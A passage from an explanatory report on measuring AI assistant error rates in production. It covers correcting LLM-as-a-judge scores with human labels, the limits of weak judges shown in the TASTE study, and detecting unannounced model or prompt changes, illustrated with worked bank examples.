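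A team may never revert a faulty change. It may repair the fault with another change, or keep the code because other parts of the product now depend on it. He et al. note that reverts and follow-up fixes miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

The chance of noticing a defect may also have changed. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If fewer people read the code, defects could increase while the revert rate stays steady, just as card disputes could fall because cardholders have stopped reading their statements.

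A better record would link every revert, bug fix and service failure to the change that caused it. Engineers would need to score all changes at the same age, such as 90 days, and inspect a random sample of the changes that nobody reverted.

### Model judges and how to correct them

Advice and research often don't ever get a true label. If the bank's assistant advises a customer to repay a loan early, nobody learns how the customer would have fared otherwise. Operators therefore often have a second language model grade the answers. This takes minutes instead of weeks, but the second model also makes mistakes.

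Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these mistakes with a small sample that people have labelled. The correction has three steps:

1. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. These are the judge's recall and specificity.
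2. Run the judge on all the answers, and let p be the share that it accepts.
3. Estimate the true share of correct answers as θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are correct, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The judge accepts 8,100 correct answers and 300 incorrect ones, or 84% of the total. The formula gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.54/0.60, or 90%, which matches the assistant's true accuracy.

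Uncorrected judge scores also understate changes in accuracy. If accuracy fell 40 points, from 90% to 50%, the share of answers the judge accepts would fall only 24 points, from 84% to 60%.

The corrected figure can be noisy, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the human-labelled sample. If staff label 200 random answers and find 20 incorrect ones, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels would give a standard error of only 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues also work out when a judge improves on human labels alone, and this judge is not good enough.

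Such a judge can still be useful for detecting change. If its recall and specificity stay the same, the bank can reuse its estimates of them every day, and the uncertainty in those estimates largely cancels out when the bank compares two days. With 10,000 answers a day, the standard error of the change is about 0.9 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 2,400 labels a day.

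But a new version of the assistant may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose its accuracy falls to 80%, and the judge now accepts 60% of incorrect answers instead of 30%. The judge accepts 7,200 correct answers and 1,200 incorrect ones, which is again 84% of all answers, so the corrected record stays at 90% and shows none of the decline. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration sample between models for this reason, and finds that small samples can make the correction unstable. The bank should therefore have people label new answers after every update, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

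Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased under some differences between the labelled sample and the live answers, such as correct answers being more common in one than in the other. Other correction methods can fail in these cases. The guarantee does not hold if the judge's recall or specificity changes.

### When the judge is barely better than chance

On some subjects, models may be too weak to serve as judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so it may do little better than chance.

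Correcting such a judge would take a very large human-labelled sample. If its recall and specificity are both 60%, the denominator in Lee and colleagues' formula is 0.2, and dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by five. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the labelled sample, the standard error would be about 17 points. If both rates are 50%, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

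The human labels are uncertain too. Researchers agreed only about 53% of the time before any discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgements. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left only unusually clear cases.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the best model did little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more effort. A record based on these labels would still measure agreement with researchers, because nobody has carried out both proposals to see which produces better research.

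### Updates and changed prompts

Unlike the bank's fraud screener, which changes only when the bank changes it, a language model rented from a vendor may change without notice while keeping its name. The bank may also change the prompt (the standing instructions it sends with every request) or the documents and tools available to the assistant. Any of these changes can alter the error rate, so the bank should store the prompt, documents, and tools with each answer, along with the most precise model version that the vendor discloses.

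He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three model releases from the growing use of AI at the company, partly because the logs did not record which model each developer used. When they tested for a fictitious release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Metaculus can compare models more easily because it has given its own bots nearly the same prompt since 2024. Differences between those bots therefore mostly reflect the models, though the prompt may suit some models better than others.

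The bank can separate the effect of a new prompt from the effect of an update by keeping the old prompt for a random tenth of conversations. Suppose the error was 10% before both changes, and is now 8% with the new prompt and 12% with the old one. Ignoring chance, and if nothing else has changed, the update added two points and the new prompt removed four.

To detect an unannounced update, the bank can ask the assistant the same few hundred questions with known answers every day. If the results suddenly change while the prompt, documents and tools stayed the same, the vendor has probably changed the model. This check doesn't require waiting for late labels, but a fixed set of questions cannot replace the error record. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that old evaluation data can be a poor guide to later performance. Using only the most recent year of data, or extrapolating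 the trend, led to fewer large errors and better choices between models.

The judge may also change, which would alter the record even if the assistant stayed the same. The bank can check for this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers every week. A lasting shift in the share it accepts must then come from the judge or its instructions.
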